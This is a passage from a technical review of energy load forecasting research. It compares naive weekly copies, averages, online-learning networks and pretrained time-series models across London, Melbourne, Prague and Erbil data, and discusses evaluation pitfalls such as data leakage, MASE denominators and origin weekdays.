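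Until someone runs such tests, the nine-month figure is best read as a result for communities that need a forecast in October. A community that began recording in October would have a winter of data by April, and its crossover could come earlier or later than nine months.

### Why larger groups are easier to forecast

The next table shows how the error changes with the size of the group, using twelve months of training data.

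| Homes in group | Weekly copy | Nearest neighbours | Transformer | Transformer ÷ copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 45.0% | 39.0% | 36.5% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 24.9% | 21.6% | 21.2% | 0.85 |
| 50 | 12.8% | 11.2% | 10.9% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 10.1% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 0.83 |

Grouping homes reduces the error far more than changing the model does, and it helps the copy almost as much as it helps the Transformer. Moosbrugger and colleagues describe the gap between the two as stronger in large groups. The gap is larger relative to the spread between groups, which is much smaller at 100 homes, but the ratio of the errors hardly changes.

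The smoothing follows from how independent errors add up. Suppose each of N homes has a mean load μ. Its forecast error has a part of its own, with variance σ², and a part common to all the homes, with variance τ², for example because an evening is colder than expected. The homes' own errors partly cancel, so their sum has a variance of Nσ². The common errors all point the same way, so theirs is N²τ². Dividing the total RMSE by the total mean load Nμ gives

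relative RMSE = √(σ²/N + τ²) / μ

The first term shrinks as the group grows, while the second sets a floor. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, fitted a curve of this form to groups drawn from more than 180,000 Californian customers. For day-ahead forecasts they found

relative RMSE = √(3562/W + 41.9) per cent

where W is the group's mean hourly load in kWh. An average home used 1.05 kWh an hour, so the formula gives 59 per cent for one home and 8.7 per cent for 100. The floor is 6.5 per cent. The two terms are equal at 85 kWh, or about 80 homes, and beyond that point adding homes brings much less improvement.

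If the London homes were alike and their errors were independent, the copy's error would be ten times smaller for 100 homes than for one. It was only 5.7 times smaller, partly because the homes shared some errors and partly because a few heavy users can dominate a group's total.

Real feeders behave similarly. In Bracknell, the error was proportional to average demand to the power of −0.47, close to the −0.5 that independence would give, so a feeder with twice the demand had about 28 per cent less error. Haben and colleagues left twelve feeders out of this fit. Seven of them probably served homes with overnight storage heaters. Such feeders have as much demand as a large feeder, but their load is as erratic as a small one's.

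### What better accuracy is worth

Moosbrugger and colleagues also simulated a shared battery with 12 kWh of capacity per home. Each midnight, an optimiser planned the next day's charging and discharging from the load forecast and the hourly electricity prices, which the Austrian exchange publishes a day ahead. The table shows the reduction in energy costs from October to December, excluding the price of the battery.

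| Homes in group | Weekly copy | Nearest neighbours | Best network | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44% | 2.10% | 2.96% | 6.16% |
| 10 | 6.69% | 7.21% | 7.18% | 8.98% |
| 50 | 7.93% | 8.01% | 8.06% | 8.79% |
| 100 | 8.28% | 8.28% | 8.39% | 8.97% |

For 50 homes, the best network saved €936 over the three months and the copy saved €919, a difference of about 32 cents per home. The crossover at nine months therefore hardly matters financially for a community of this size with this kind of battery.

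The forecasts matter so little because the optimiser is already given the prices. It charges the battery when electricity is cheap and discharges it when it is expensive, whatever the exact load. The load forecast mainly limits how much to discharge, because the community earns nothing for electricity it sends back to the grid. With a 5 kWh battery for ten homes, that limit rarely matters, and every method saved almost the same amount, about €10.64. A single home with a 12 kWh battery reaches the limit often, and there the best network saved twice as much as the copy, though the gain was only €4.55.

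The gap in savings between the tested forecasts and a perfect one overstates what better accuracy could add. To guard against forecast errors, Moosbrugger and colleagues required the optimiser to plan for the grid to supply at least 15 per cent of the forecast load in every hour. They dropped this rule for the perfect forecast, which accounts for some of its extra savings.

The more accurate method doesn't always save more money either. For 100 homes, the copy saved 48 cents more in total than nearest neighbours despite its larger error. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which a lower RMSE didn't lead to lower costs. In *Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management* (2026), Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues simulated a community of 1,000 Australian homes and found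 that adding load forecasts to the controller saved another A$326 a year, or 33 cents per home. That figure is rough because it comes from a single training run with poor forecasts.

Forecast accuracy matters more when the highest load determines the bill. *Effect of Short-term and High-resolution Load Forecasting Errors on Microgrid Operation Costs* (2022) reports that, compared with a perfect forecast, forecasts with an average error of about 12 per cent hardly changed a small local grid's total costs but raised its peak power charges by 20.2 per cent.

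The best method for peaks may also differ from the best one overall. Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, issued daily forecasts for 485 British feeders over a year. They divided the MAE by a level close to each feeder's highest demand in the previous fortnight. The seven-day average had the lowest error overall, 0.091, against 0.094 for the pretrained model Chronos-2. In the half-hours when demand was at least 80 per cent of that level, the seven-day average had an error of 0.199, against 0.138 for Chronos-2.

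Part of that advantage comes from how they used Chronos-2. It predicts a range of possible loads, and they took the 70th percentile as the forecast instead of the median. A deliberately high forecast will do better in hours selected for high demand. Adding a safety margin to the seven-day average would help it in the same hours, but they didn't include that baseline.

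## Building energy use during the COVID-19 lockdowns

The London networks faced a predictable change when they had to forecast an autumn and early winter after training on other seasons. The COVID-19 lockdowns, by contrast, altered energy use within days, and nothing in earlier training data resembled them. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the lockdowns in Melbourne to compare forecasts that copy past values, models fitted once and models that keep learning. In the one building complex with full results, most models fitted once beat every copied forecast before the first lockdown but afterwards lost to the one that copied the previous week. Most models that kept learning stayed more accurate than the copied forecasts throughout.

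### Thirteen building complexes in Melbourne

The data are hourly electricity readings from around Melbourne's central business district. For privacy, the readings are totals for 13 complexes of neighbouring buildings, which mix homes, offices and shops. The records cover between one and a half and three years, and nearly all end in December 2020. The average load ranges from 0.9 to 294 kWh an hour.

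Prabowo and colleagues divided the test into five periods: before the first lockdown, the first lockdown (23 March to 30 May 2020), the reopening, the second lockdown (2 August to 27 October) and the rest of the year. The boundaries are debatable because their companion paper, *Continually learning out-of-distribution spatiotemporal data for robust energy forecasting* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), dates the second lockdown from 8 July, which puts more than three weeks of renewed restrictions in the reopening period.

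Each model learned from a complex's first three months of readings, and the following month served for tuning. There were eleven distinct baselines:

- three naive forecasts, namely the last-value forecast, the daily copy and the weekly copy
- five models fitted once: a random forest, XGBoost (boosted decision trees), vector autoregression or VAR (a linear model of recent values), an LSTM and N-BEATS, a neural network designed for time series
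- the VAR, the LSTM and N-BEATS again, this time adjusting their weights after every new reading

Exponential smoothing was also tested, but its best setting made it identical to the last-value forecast. The favoured method, FSNet, is a network that keeps learning and stores its past adjustments in a memory. When an old pattern returns, it can reuse those adjustments instead of learning the pattern again.

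### A sudden shift in complex 8

The table gives the MAE in kWh for complex 8, whose load averaged 160 kWh an hour over three years. These versions of the models had no temperature or pedestrian data.

| | Before lockdown | First lockdown | Reopening | Second lockdown | Rest of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 53.7 | 50.6 | 60.7 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Daily copy | 70.8 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 89.3 |
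| Weekly copy | 45.3 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 53.2 |
| Random forest, fitted once | 21.4 | 192.5 | 235.3 | 182.9 | 134.9 |
| LSTM, fitted once | 18.0 | 180.3 | 220.8 | 171.1 | 125.3 |
| N-BEATS, fitted once | 11.7 | 87.4 | 107.0 | 83.1 | 61.6 |
| LSTM, updated | 11.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 13.5 |
| N-BEATS, updated | 7.9 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 13.8 |
| FSNet | 5.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.1 |

The random forest's error grew ninefold in the first lockdown, while the updated LSTM's error roughly doubled. The complex's load probably rose, even though lockdowns emptied many offices, because the random forest's errors during that lockdown exceeded the complex's average load. A new tenant could have affected the forecasts in the same way.

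Updating didn't always help. The VAR's error was the same with and without it in every period, and rose from 12.7 to 89.6 kWh in the first lockdown. This is possibly because the researchers tuned the model's learning rate on a single calm month, when changing the model very little is the safest choice.

The copies' errors look surprisingly large compared with the models', even before the lockdown. Prabowo and colleagues don't state the forecast horizon, so the copies and the models may not have faced quite the same task. Changes along a row are therefore more reliable evidence than differences between rows. The researchers also limited the models' forecasts to the range between the lowest and highest readings in each period. Nobody knows that range in advance, so this is a form of data leakage that gave the models some help.

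FSNet was the best method in all the other complexes except complex 1, where a VAR fitted once did better. In nine of the 13 complexes, the best method made its largest errors before the lockdowns, not during them. Prabowo and colleagues attribute this to steadier loads while people stayed at home. Adding pedestrian counts from the city's streets helped in only five complexes.

The companion paper compares day-ahead forecasts from one convolutional network, with and without updating, in four of the complexes. Updating cut the network's error by 44 to 65 per cent before the first lockdown and by 56 to 75 per cent afterwards. Most of the benefit was already present before the lockdown, probably because three months of training data cover only one season.

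### How quickly each forecast adapts

A hypothetical building uses an average of 100 kWh a day, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 kWh. Several floors then close, and the average drops permanently to 60 kWh a day.

On the first day after the drop, every forecast is about 40 kWh too high. The daily copy has the new level from the second day, while the weekly copy repeats old readings for seven days. A model that forecasts the average of the last W days, refitted daily, has old data in its window for W days. On day d after the drop it is too high by

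40 × (W − d + 1)/W

which adds up to 40 × (W + 1)/2 kWh. A model fitted once on the calendar alone stays 40 kWh too high. An expanding window does improve, but never quite gets rid of the old level.

The last two columns show the RMSE over a year of daily forecasts, first without a drop in energy use and then with one. For the model fitted once, the drop comes halfway through the year.

| Forecast | Days affected | Total excess (kWh) | RMSE, no drop | RMSE, one drop |
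|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily copy | 1 | 40 | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| Weekly copy | 7 | 280 | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| 7-day window | 7 | 160 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| 28-day window | 28 | 580 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| 84-day window | 84 | 1,700 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| Fitted once | No end | 7,320 by year's end | 10.0 | 30.0 |

When energy use does not drop, the errors follow from the earlier formulas for independent noise. The daily copy adapts quickly, but its RMSE is 41 per cent above the best possible, compared with 7 per cent for the seven-day window. The increase is larger for a model with many weights to estimate, like the three-week gas regression.

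A rough formula gives the best window for this simple model. Over T days, noise in the average adds about Tσ²/W to the total squared error, and one shift of size Δ adds about Δ²W/3. The sum is smallest at

W = (σ/Δ) × √(3T)

For the invented building this is about 8 days, but it would be 33 days if the drop were only 10 kWh. A forecaster has to choose the window before knowing whether there will be another shift or how large it will be.

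A model fitted once can still partly adapt if its inputs include recent readings. For example, if a model forecasts 30 kWh plus 0.7 times yesterday's reading, it is correct on average at the old level of 100 kWh. When use drops to 60 kWh, it predicts 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 kWh from the second day. The forecast has then fallen by 70 per cent of the drop, but it stays 12 kWh too high because the constant 30 was fitted to the old level. The results for complex 8 fit this explanation, as N-BEATS, whose only input was recent load, coped best of the models in the table that were fitted once.

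The weekly copy's results fit too. The forest's error rose by about 170 kWh in the first lockdown, which is a rough estimate of the shift. If the weekly copy missed by that much on seven of the 69 days, its average error should have risen by about 13 kWh, close to the actual rise of 12 kWh.

Forecasts for whole countries had the same problem to a lesser degree. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that the additive models used by the French supplier EDF are usually off by around 1 per cent for national demand, but were off by around 5 per cent in the first weeks of lockdown. An additive model sums separate effects, such as those of temperature and time of year. Obst and colleagues gave each effect a multiplier that normally changed slowly but could make one large jump at the start of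 the lockdown. The model therefore doesn't always have to discount older data quickly. Someone does have to know the date of the break, which is easy for a lockdown because the government announces it.

### Learning from readings that haven't arrived

Tests of models that keep learning are prone to data leakage. The outcome of a 24-hour forecast isn't fully known until 24 hours later. If a test moves forward one hour and immediately trains the model on all 24 target readings, 23 of them are still in the future. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act Now*, found this error in existing online forecasting methods. Once they removed it, updating a network could make it less accurate than leaving it unchanged. Neither Melbourne study explains how it handled the delay, so leakage may account for some of the updated models' advantage.

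Even an update that uses only outcomes already observed learns from conditions that are a day old, and *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) identifies this delay as a cause of error in itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmix Drift*, trained only on such outcomes. One of their data sets has hourly readings from hundreds of electricity customers. The table gives the MAE for forecasts a day ahead, on standardised data.

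| Network | Fitted once | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.659 | 0.401 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 0.297 | 0.294 |
| iTransformer (transformer) | 0.289 | 0.287 |

Updating greatly improved the older convolutional network but barely changed the two transformers. FSNet, which is built on that convolutional network, had an error of 0.390, well above that of either transformer fitted once. The transformers probably did well without updating because they subtract the average of the recent input readings before forecasting and add it back afterwards, so their forecasts drop when the load drops, even though their weights stay the same. The best updating method, designed by Li and colleagues, reduced the iTransformer's error to 0.278, about 4 per cent below that of the version fitted once. These customers' readings don't include a lockdown, so the test doesn't show how the transformers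 would have done in Melbourne.

### Switching models at change points

Another approach is to look for points where a series changes behaviour and use different models before and after the change. Svoboda, Basterrech and colleagues (2023), in *A Natural Gas Consumption Forecasting System for Continual Learning Scenarios*, tested it on hourly gas use across Prague, which had about 423,000 customers in 2018, and on electricity load. Every midnight, 24 decision trees each forecast one of the next 24 hours. The trees kept learning each day from 2013 to 2020.

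An algorithm called PELT divided the first year into segments with different average levels. It balances how well the segments fit against a penalty for each extra change point. Three different penalties gave 4, 7 and 13 change points in the gas data. Each segment had its own set of trees.

PELT ran only on the 2013 data, and the system switched trees with the seasons on the same dates every year, so it can't detect a new break such as a lockdown. The table gives the average error from 2014 to 2020 as a symmetric percentage, which divides each error by the mean of the forecast and the actual value.

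| | Gas | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| One set of trees all year | 12.94% | 6.84% |
| One set per calendar quarter | 13.14% | 7.25% |
| Fewest change points | 12.32% | 6.83% |
| Medium number | 12.60% | 6.83% |
| Most change points | 13.09% | 6.99% |
| Best neural network | 16.49% | 7.73% |

For gas, four change points reduced the error by about 5 per cent compared with a single set of trees, but for electricity the gain was negligible. With 13 change points, the gas forecasts were worse than with none. Svoboda and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to short-lived changes. Each set of trees was also trained on less data.

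The design could even slow recovery from a lasting break. The trees for April are trained only in April, so after a shift in June, they start the following April with no training on the new pattern. Their forecasts can reflect the shift only through the 72 hours of recent readings among their inputs. A single set of trees used all year would by then have been trained on ten months of data from after the shift. Svoboda and colleagues didn't include a baseline that copies the value from a day or a week earlier, which would have shown how hard the series were to forecast.

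A system that reacts to new breaks has to keep running its detector as data arrive. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tried this for forecasts of computing capacity, refitting a model only when a detector found a change. In most cases this was about as accurate as refitting every month, and less time was spent refitting. For models of how buildings heat up and cool down, *Adapting to Change* (2025) recommends monthly updates. It found that renovations and changes in occupancy harmed models trained on one building alone more than those that started from a general model of many buildings.

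### How one break decides the ranking

In complex 8, which forecast has the lower error depends on when the test ends. Before the first lockdown, the LSTM fitted once had a relative error of 0.40 against the weekly copy. If the test began on 1 May 2018, after the training and tuning months, the pooled MAE to the end of 2020, weighted by the length of each period, is 63 kWh for the LSTM and 45 kWh for the copy, a relative error of 1.4. The lead that the LSTM built up over almost two years would have disappeared by late July 2020, or sooner if the copies' errors are overstated.

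A pooled error can also hide periods when a model does badly. N-BEATS fitted once has a pooled MAE of 33 kWh, 27 per cent lower than the weekly copy's, but its error was higher than the copy's in each of the four periods after the first lockdown began. The copy would therefore have been the better choice for January 2021. In complex 11, XGBoost's error before the lockdown was 4.8 kWh, only slightly above FSNet's 4.1. In the first lockdown it rose to 21.2 kWh, nearly ten times FSNet's error in the same period.

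The Prague electricity results show that this can happen without a dramatic break. One version switched between neighbouring sets of trees around each change point. Over seven years, its average error was 7.74 per cent with the most change points and 6.83 per cent with the fewest. In 2020, however, using the most change points gave the lower median error in six of the twelve months.

Plotting each method's error by week or month, alongside the error of a baseline that copies past load, shows when the methods' ranking reverses. The baseline is needed because the load may become easier or harder to forecast, as it did in Melbourne. The pooled error still describes the whole test, but the ranking it gives depends on how much of the test comes after the break. Even thousands of hourly errors from one lockdown are evidence about a single event, so they can't show how often a building will face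 another.

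## Thirty-eight homes in Erbil: pretrained models against a weekly copy

A model fitted once becomes outdated, and one that keeps learning needs maintenance. Pretrained forecasting models are another option, because their weights stay fixed but they use a home's recent readings for each forecast. Neupane tested three on daily electricity readings from 38 homes in Erbil, without training them on any Erbil data. In forecasts for the week ahead, the best ones had 22 per cent less error than a weekly copy and beat it in every home. Averaging past readings might have achieved much of that gain, but Neupane didn't test this. Exponential smoothing, a far simpler method, did almost as well as the pretrained models.

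### The homes and the test

Truska Jaf and Ibrahim Hamarash published the readings in a data set called ESHED-38, along with weather records and a survey of each home. The readings run from 14 May 2020 to 17 June 2025 without a missing day. Median daily use ranges from about 7 to 36 kWh across the homes. Use is highest in winter, with January 27 per cent above a home's average and July 22 per cent below. Summer days often pass 45 °C, yet the meters show no rise for cooling, possibly because air conditioners run on private generators that the meters don't record. Use varies little by day of the week. It is about 6 per cent above average on Fridays, the main day of the weekend, and within 3 per cent of average on every other day.

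The test covers the last 359 days and compares 24 configurations. Each configuration is a model with a particular set of inputs, so some models appear twice, with and without weather data. From each of 48 origins, spaced a week apart, every configuration forecasts the next 30 days for every home, which makes 54,720 daily forecasts per configuration. Because the 30-day forecasts overlap, they cover only about 13,600 different days of use across the 38 homes, most of them several times.

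Neupane fitted exponential smoothing and other statistical models to each home separately, and trained boosted decision trees and four neural networks on all the homes together. The pretrained models were Amazon's Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt and Google's TimesFM-2.5. The table gives each model's MAE relative to the weekly copy's, calculated for each home and averaged across homes with a geometric mean.

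| | Next day | Days 1–7 | Days 1–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.746 | 0.780 | 0.810 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| Average of seven models' forecasts | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.799 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.824 |
| N-HiTS, the best neural network | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
| Last value | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

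Over days 1 to 7, Chronos-2 had an average error of 5.53 kWh a day, compared with 7.05 for the weekly copy. Of the 23 other configurations, 18 beat the weekly copy in all 38 homes. The last-value forecast did about as well as the weekly copy, which makes sense given how little the day of the week matters in these homes.

LightGBM loses the least accuracy as the horizon grows. Its inputs include the day of the year and the reading from 364 days earlier, which may help it predict seasonal changes, whereas the exponential smoothing model had no yearly cycle.

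Pretrained models also save time. Chronos-2 took 8.5 seconds on one graphics processor to forecast from all 48 origins, while exponential smoothing took 4.6 minutes.

### How much of the gain is averaging

The forecasts that Neupane plots from 28 July 2024 are nearly flat lines at about each home's recent level of use. The leading models don't predict which days will be unusually high or low. The weekly copy does, in effect, because it repeats all of last week's ups and downs.

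A plain average could gain in the same way. With independent noise, a seven-day average has a relative error of 0.756, and the limit for longer averages is 0.707. The same figures hold for correlated readings if r is the same at every lag involved, as it roughly is in two of the Erbil homes over the first two weeks. With s as the standard deviation of the readings,

mean squared error of an N-day average = s²(1 − r)(1 + 1/N)

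The weekly copy's expected squared error is 2s²(1 − r), so r cancels in the ratio of the two errors. The pretrained models' values of 0.75 to 0.78 fall in the same range.

That comparison mixes two measures, since the limit applies to the RMSE and the models' scores use the MAE. Neupane also reports R² for days 1 to 7, with 0.414 for the weekly copy and 0.636 for Chronos-2, so Chronos-2 has a relative RMSE of √(0.364/0.586) = 0.79. If r were constant, a seven-day average would do slightly better, at 0.756. In practice r falls slowly as the lag grows, so the average's relative RMSE would be somewhat above 0.756. It might be a little better or a little worse than that of Chronos-2, and only a test on the same days can show which.

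Exponential smoothing is the closest thing to an average among the 24 configurations. In its simplest form, it moves its estimate of the current level part of the way towards each new reading:

new level = old level + α × (new reading − old level)

With α = 0.25, this removes as much independent noise as a seven-day average, while giving recent days more weight. Neupane's version could also add a trend and a weekly pattern. Over days 1 to 7, Chronos-2's relative error was only 1.4 per cent lower than that of exponential smoothing. Their squared errors were nearly equal, with an R² of 0.636 for Chronos-2 and 0.637 for exponential smoothing.

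The boosted trees relied on averages too. Neupane measured each input's contribution to one version of LightGBM by its split gain, the total reduction in training error from the points where the trees divide the data on that input. The mean of the past seven days accounted for 75 per cent of the gain, and all the moving averages together accounted for 83 per cent. Together, sixteen weather inputs accounted for 5 per cent, and 22 facts from the household survey for 0.1 per cent.

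The 75 per cent suggests that a 7-day mean should have been one of the baselines. It doesn't mean that this baseline would be three-quarters as good as the full model, because when several inputs carry similar information, as a 7-day and a 28-day mean do, the credit goes to whichever one the trees happen to split on.

A baseline for this test could also use the median of recent days, since forecasting the median minimises the expected MAE. When Neupane first trained the trees on squared errors, 57 per cent of the actual readings fell below their forecasts. Training on absolute errors reduced that share to 51 per cent. A plain average would have the same upward bias, so part of any lead the models have over it on the MAE could come from that bias rather than from a better estimate of the home's level.

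### A copy with a MASE of 0.86

In Erbil, a MASE below 1 does not mean that a model beat the naive forecast, because the weekly copy itself has a MASE of 0.861 over days 1 to 7. The last-value forecast has 0.859, and all 24 configurations are below 1.

This happens because Neupane divides each home's MAE by the weekly copy's error from May 2020 to June 2024, when use was more volatile than in the test year. Chronos-2's MASE of 0.673 therefore looks like a 33 per cent improvement on the copy, when the true figure is about 22 per cent. A model with a MASE of 0.90 would appear to be 10 per cent better than the copy, but its error would actually be almost 5 per cent higher.

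The season of the test matters even more. On test days with a recorded temperature below 15 °C, the weekly copy has a MASE of about 1.08 and the average of seven models about 0.84. Above 35 °C, the figures are 0.62 and 0.48. A test run only in summer would therefore make the copy appear 38 per cent better than itself. The relative error, which is the models' figure divided by the copy's, barely changes, at 0.78 on the cold days and 0.77 on the hot ones. This is why Neupane uses relative errors for his main comparisons.

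*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) defines MASE differently. It divides the model's error by the error of a daily copy on the same test window, so a value below 1 does mean that the model beat the copy on that window. It excludes windows where the copy's error is zero and any ratio above 100. Readers have to check which data the denominator comes from before comparing MASE values between studies.

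### Every origin is a Sunday

The stride in the Erbil test is exactly seven days, so all 48 origins fall on a Sunday and the next-day column in the results table covers only Mondays. Chronos-2 had the best next-day forecasts for Mondays and may well be the best for other days too, but the test has no next-day forecasts for them.

The average of seven models does worst on Fridays, with a MASE of 0.81 over the full 30 days, compared with 0.72 on Tuesdays. From a Sunday origin, the first Friday is five days ahead, so Fridays affect the weekly and monthly scores but not the next-day score. Some of the increase in error between one day and one week ahead could therefore come from testing different days of the week rather than from the longer horizon.

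Using the same weekday for every origin also affects the last-value forecast. Iraq's weekend is Friday and Saturday, so this forecast always repeats a working day. If the origins had been Fridays, it would have repeated the extra weekend use for a month. The difference would be small in these homes, but it could decide the result in an office. In a European office, a last-value forecast made from Sunday's use would fail on Monday every week, while one made from Tuesday's use would look excellent on Wednesday.

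An eight-day stride would solve the problem by fitting 42 origins into the same test period, six on each day of the week. Obermeier and colleagues use a stride of 132 steps, which is 33 hours for 15-minute data, so their 35 origins fall at 35 different hours of the week. But these origins span less than seven weeks, so the test covers only part of a year. The team checked a few longer series and found that the season had no notable effect on their overall results.

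### One cold week and a repeated year of weather

The average of seven models gave one of its best weekly forecasts on 24 November 2024, with a MASE of 0.49, and its worst a week later, with 1.17. The heating season had started abruptly, and none of the models predicted it. The weekly copy's worst forecast came on 2 March 2025, when use fell as the weather warmed and the copy repeated the higher use of the colder week before.

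One week like this can affect the yearly score as much as the choice of model. The seven-model average's MASE for the December forecast was about 0.5 higher than usual. Averaged over 48 origins, that adds 0.01 to its score for the year, which equals the gap between Chronos-2 and exponential smoothing.

All the homes also went through the same cold week. In Neupane's significance tests, which count each home as a separate piece of evidence, Chronos-2 is better than every other configuration at forecasting one day ahead. This is good evidence that the ranking holds across homes in Erbil on those 48 Mondays, but weaker evidence about another year, when the cold might arrive more gradually.

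Heating seems to drive electricity use in these homes too, so temperature forecasts might have helped with the December jump, as they do for gas. Neupane tested this by giving seven of the models the recorded weather for the days they were forecasting, but all seven became less accurate. Chronos-2's MASE rose from 0.673 to 0.689, and N-HiTS's rose from 0.691 to 0.770.

The likely reason is that the weather record isn't real. It stores mean temperatures to eight or more decimal places, so two days should almost never match exactly. Yet on 68 per cent of dates, at least one temperature value also appears on two or more other dates. These dates form three blocks of roughly a year each, beginning in May of 2020, 2022 and 2024. The simplest explanation is that someone filled gaps in the record by pasting in the same year of weather three times. The years in between could be genuine, or they could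 be another sequence used twice, which Neupane's check would not detect.

The last block covers almost the whole test. The models probably received another year's weather, so their losses don't measure the value of knowing the temperature. If the record had been genuine, the test would have had data leakage instead.

### Fixed weights and fresh readings

The neural networks in Erbil did worse than exponential smoothing, but the test design gave them some disadvantages. Neupane trained them only once, before the test began, but refitted the statistical models and the trees every four weeks. The networks did receive new readings at every origin, so their forecasts could follow a change in level. But their input covered only the latest 120 days, compared with up to 512 for the pretrained models. In December, Chronos-2 could therefore use readings from the previous winter, while N-HiTS could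 draw on that winter only through what it had learned in training.

The networks also had little training data, only 38 series of about 1,320 days each. The pretrained models had been trained on far more series, though unrelated ones. Neupane argues that this prepared them well for a task that consists mainly of recognising a level and judging how far readings stray from it.

*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* uses hourly data from 314 British and German homes, in a test more favourable to the networks. The researchers retrained four transformer networks from scratch at every origin, on a sliding window of the latest 365 days. They gave all the models, including the pretrained ones, the same amount of recent history for each forecast. The table shows the MAE for the next 24 hours, on standardised data. PatchTST is the best of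 the retrained networks.

| Recent history | Last value | Average at the same hour | PatchTST | Chronos-Bolt | TimesFM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 days | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 7 days | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With only one day of history, the average has a single reading for each hour, so it is the same as a daily copy. Averaging seven days reduces the error from 0.64 to 0.55, as the third column shows. Chronos-Bolt has an error of 0.47, so averaging accounts for about half of the pretrained model's lead over a daily copy.

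The other half is a real advantage over the seven-day average, 15 per cent by this measure. Stale weights in the competing networks can't explain it either, because PatchTST had fresh weights and still lost when it had four or seven days of history. But the lead is smaller on the benchmark's other measures. The table gives the reduction in error from using Chronos-Bolt instead of the average, across all history lengths and horizons. The last column uses the measure that allows for small timing errors, here with shifts of up to an hour.

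| Homes | By MAE | By root of the squared error | With timing shifts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh area (254) | 16% | 9% | 3% |
| Lower Saxony (34) | 14% | 8% | 3% |
| Loughborough (20) | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Konstanz (6) | 11% | 7% | 5% |

These figures make Chronos-Bolt look better than it is, because in a third of the tests the average was calculated from only one day of data. The researchers conclude that most of the pretrained models produce forecasts too conservative to predict peaks well. Replacing the average with one of these models would do little to help someone predict when a home's load will peak.

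Two of the pretrained models, Lag-Llama and Moirai, had a higher MAE than the average on every data set where the researchers tested them. Both normally use more than a week of history, which may explain their poor results.

### Households in the FETS benchmark

Obermeier and colleagues compared pretrained models with tree-based ones on 54 energy series, from national demand to electricity prices. Chronos-2 with weather and calendar inputs had a median normalised RMSE of 0.472 across all the series, compared with 0.611 for XGBoost, which they tuned separately for each series. They conclude that pretrained models can replace much of the work of building a model for each task.

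The results are less clear for the seven household series. Six come from single homes and one is the sum of ten. All seven are German and use 15-minute steps.

| Model | Median normalised RMSE |
|---|---|
| FlowState (pretrained) | 0.775 |
| XGBoost, all steps at once | 0.783 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.785 |
| Chronos-2 with calendar inputs | 0.791 |
| XGBoost, one step at a time | 0.985 |
| Random forest, one step at a time | 1.00 |

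XGBoost did badly when it predicted one step, used that prediction as an input for the next, and repeated this up to 288 times. Small errors can build up this way. When it predicted the whole horizon at once, it was as accurate as the pretrained models. For households, then, much of the apparent advantage of pretraining comes from how the researchers set up XGBoost.

The main results table has no row for a copy or an average, but the spread of the data gives a rough baseline. Always forecasting a home's long-run mean gives a normalised RMSE equal to the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the median of this ratio across the seven series is 0.94. The models' errors come from shorter periods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the step-by-step tree models were no better than a constant. The pretrained models were better, though not by a wide margin. A seven-day average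 would be much harder to beat than a constant.

### When the training data contain the test

Pretrained models learn from large public datasets, which researchers often also use to test forecasts. Chronos, TimesFM and Time-MoE were trained on the 2011–2014 Portuguese meter readings, and Chronos, Moirai and Time-MoE were trained on the London smart-meter readings. BuildingsBench contains readings from both places, so *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* rejects it as a test for pretrained models. BuildingsBench is still a fair test for the networks that Emami and colleagues trained on simulated buildings.

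A model that has trained on the test readings may partly memorise them, which is data leakage. A weekly copy can't benefit from this, so leakage makes the model's relative error look lower than it would be for a new home. In Erbil the leading pretrained models were only 1 or 2 per cent ahead of exponential smoothing, so even a slight leak could have changed the ranking.

The publication date makes such a leak unlikely. Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, and Jaf and Hamarash released version 2 of ESHED-38 in May 2026. An earlier version of the data could have leaked only if it was available before Chronos-2 was trained. The readings run to June 2025, so the last months of the test were recorded only shortly before the model came out. Neupane is almost certain that the pretraining collections contain no household meters from Iraq.

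For older data, researchers have to check whether the test series appear in a model's training data. The household benchmark left Moirai, Sundial and Time-MoE out of its Edinburgh test because their training data included the Edinburgh readings. Obermeier and colleagues checked their 54 series against the training sources each model's developers disclose and found no overlap. They also reran the comparison on the series least likely to have leaked into the training data, including private heating data and recently released grid data. Chronos-2 still beat XGBoost, with an error of 0.38 against 0.46.

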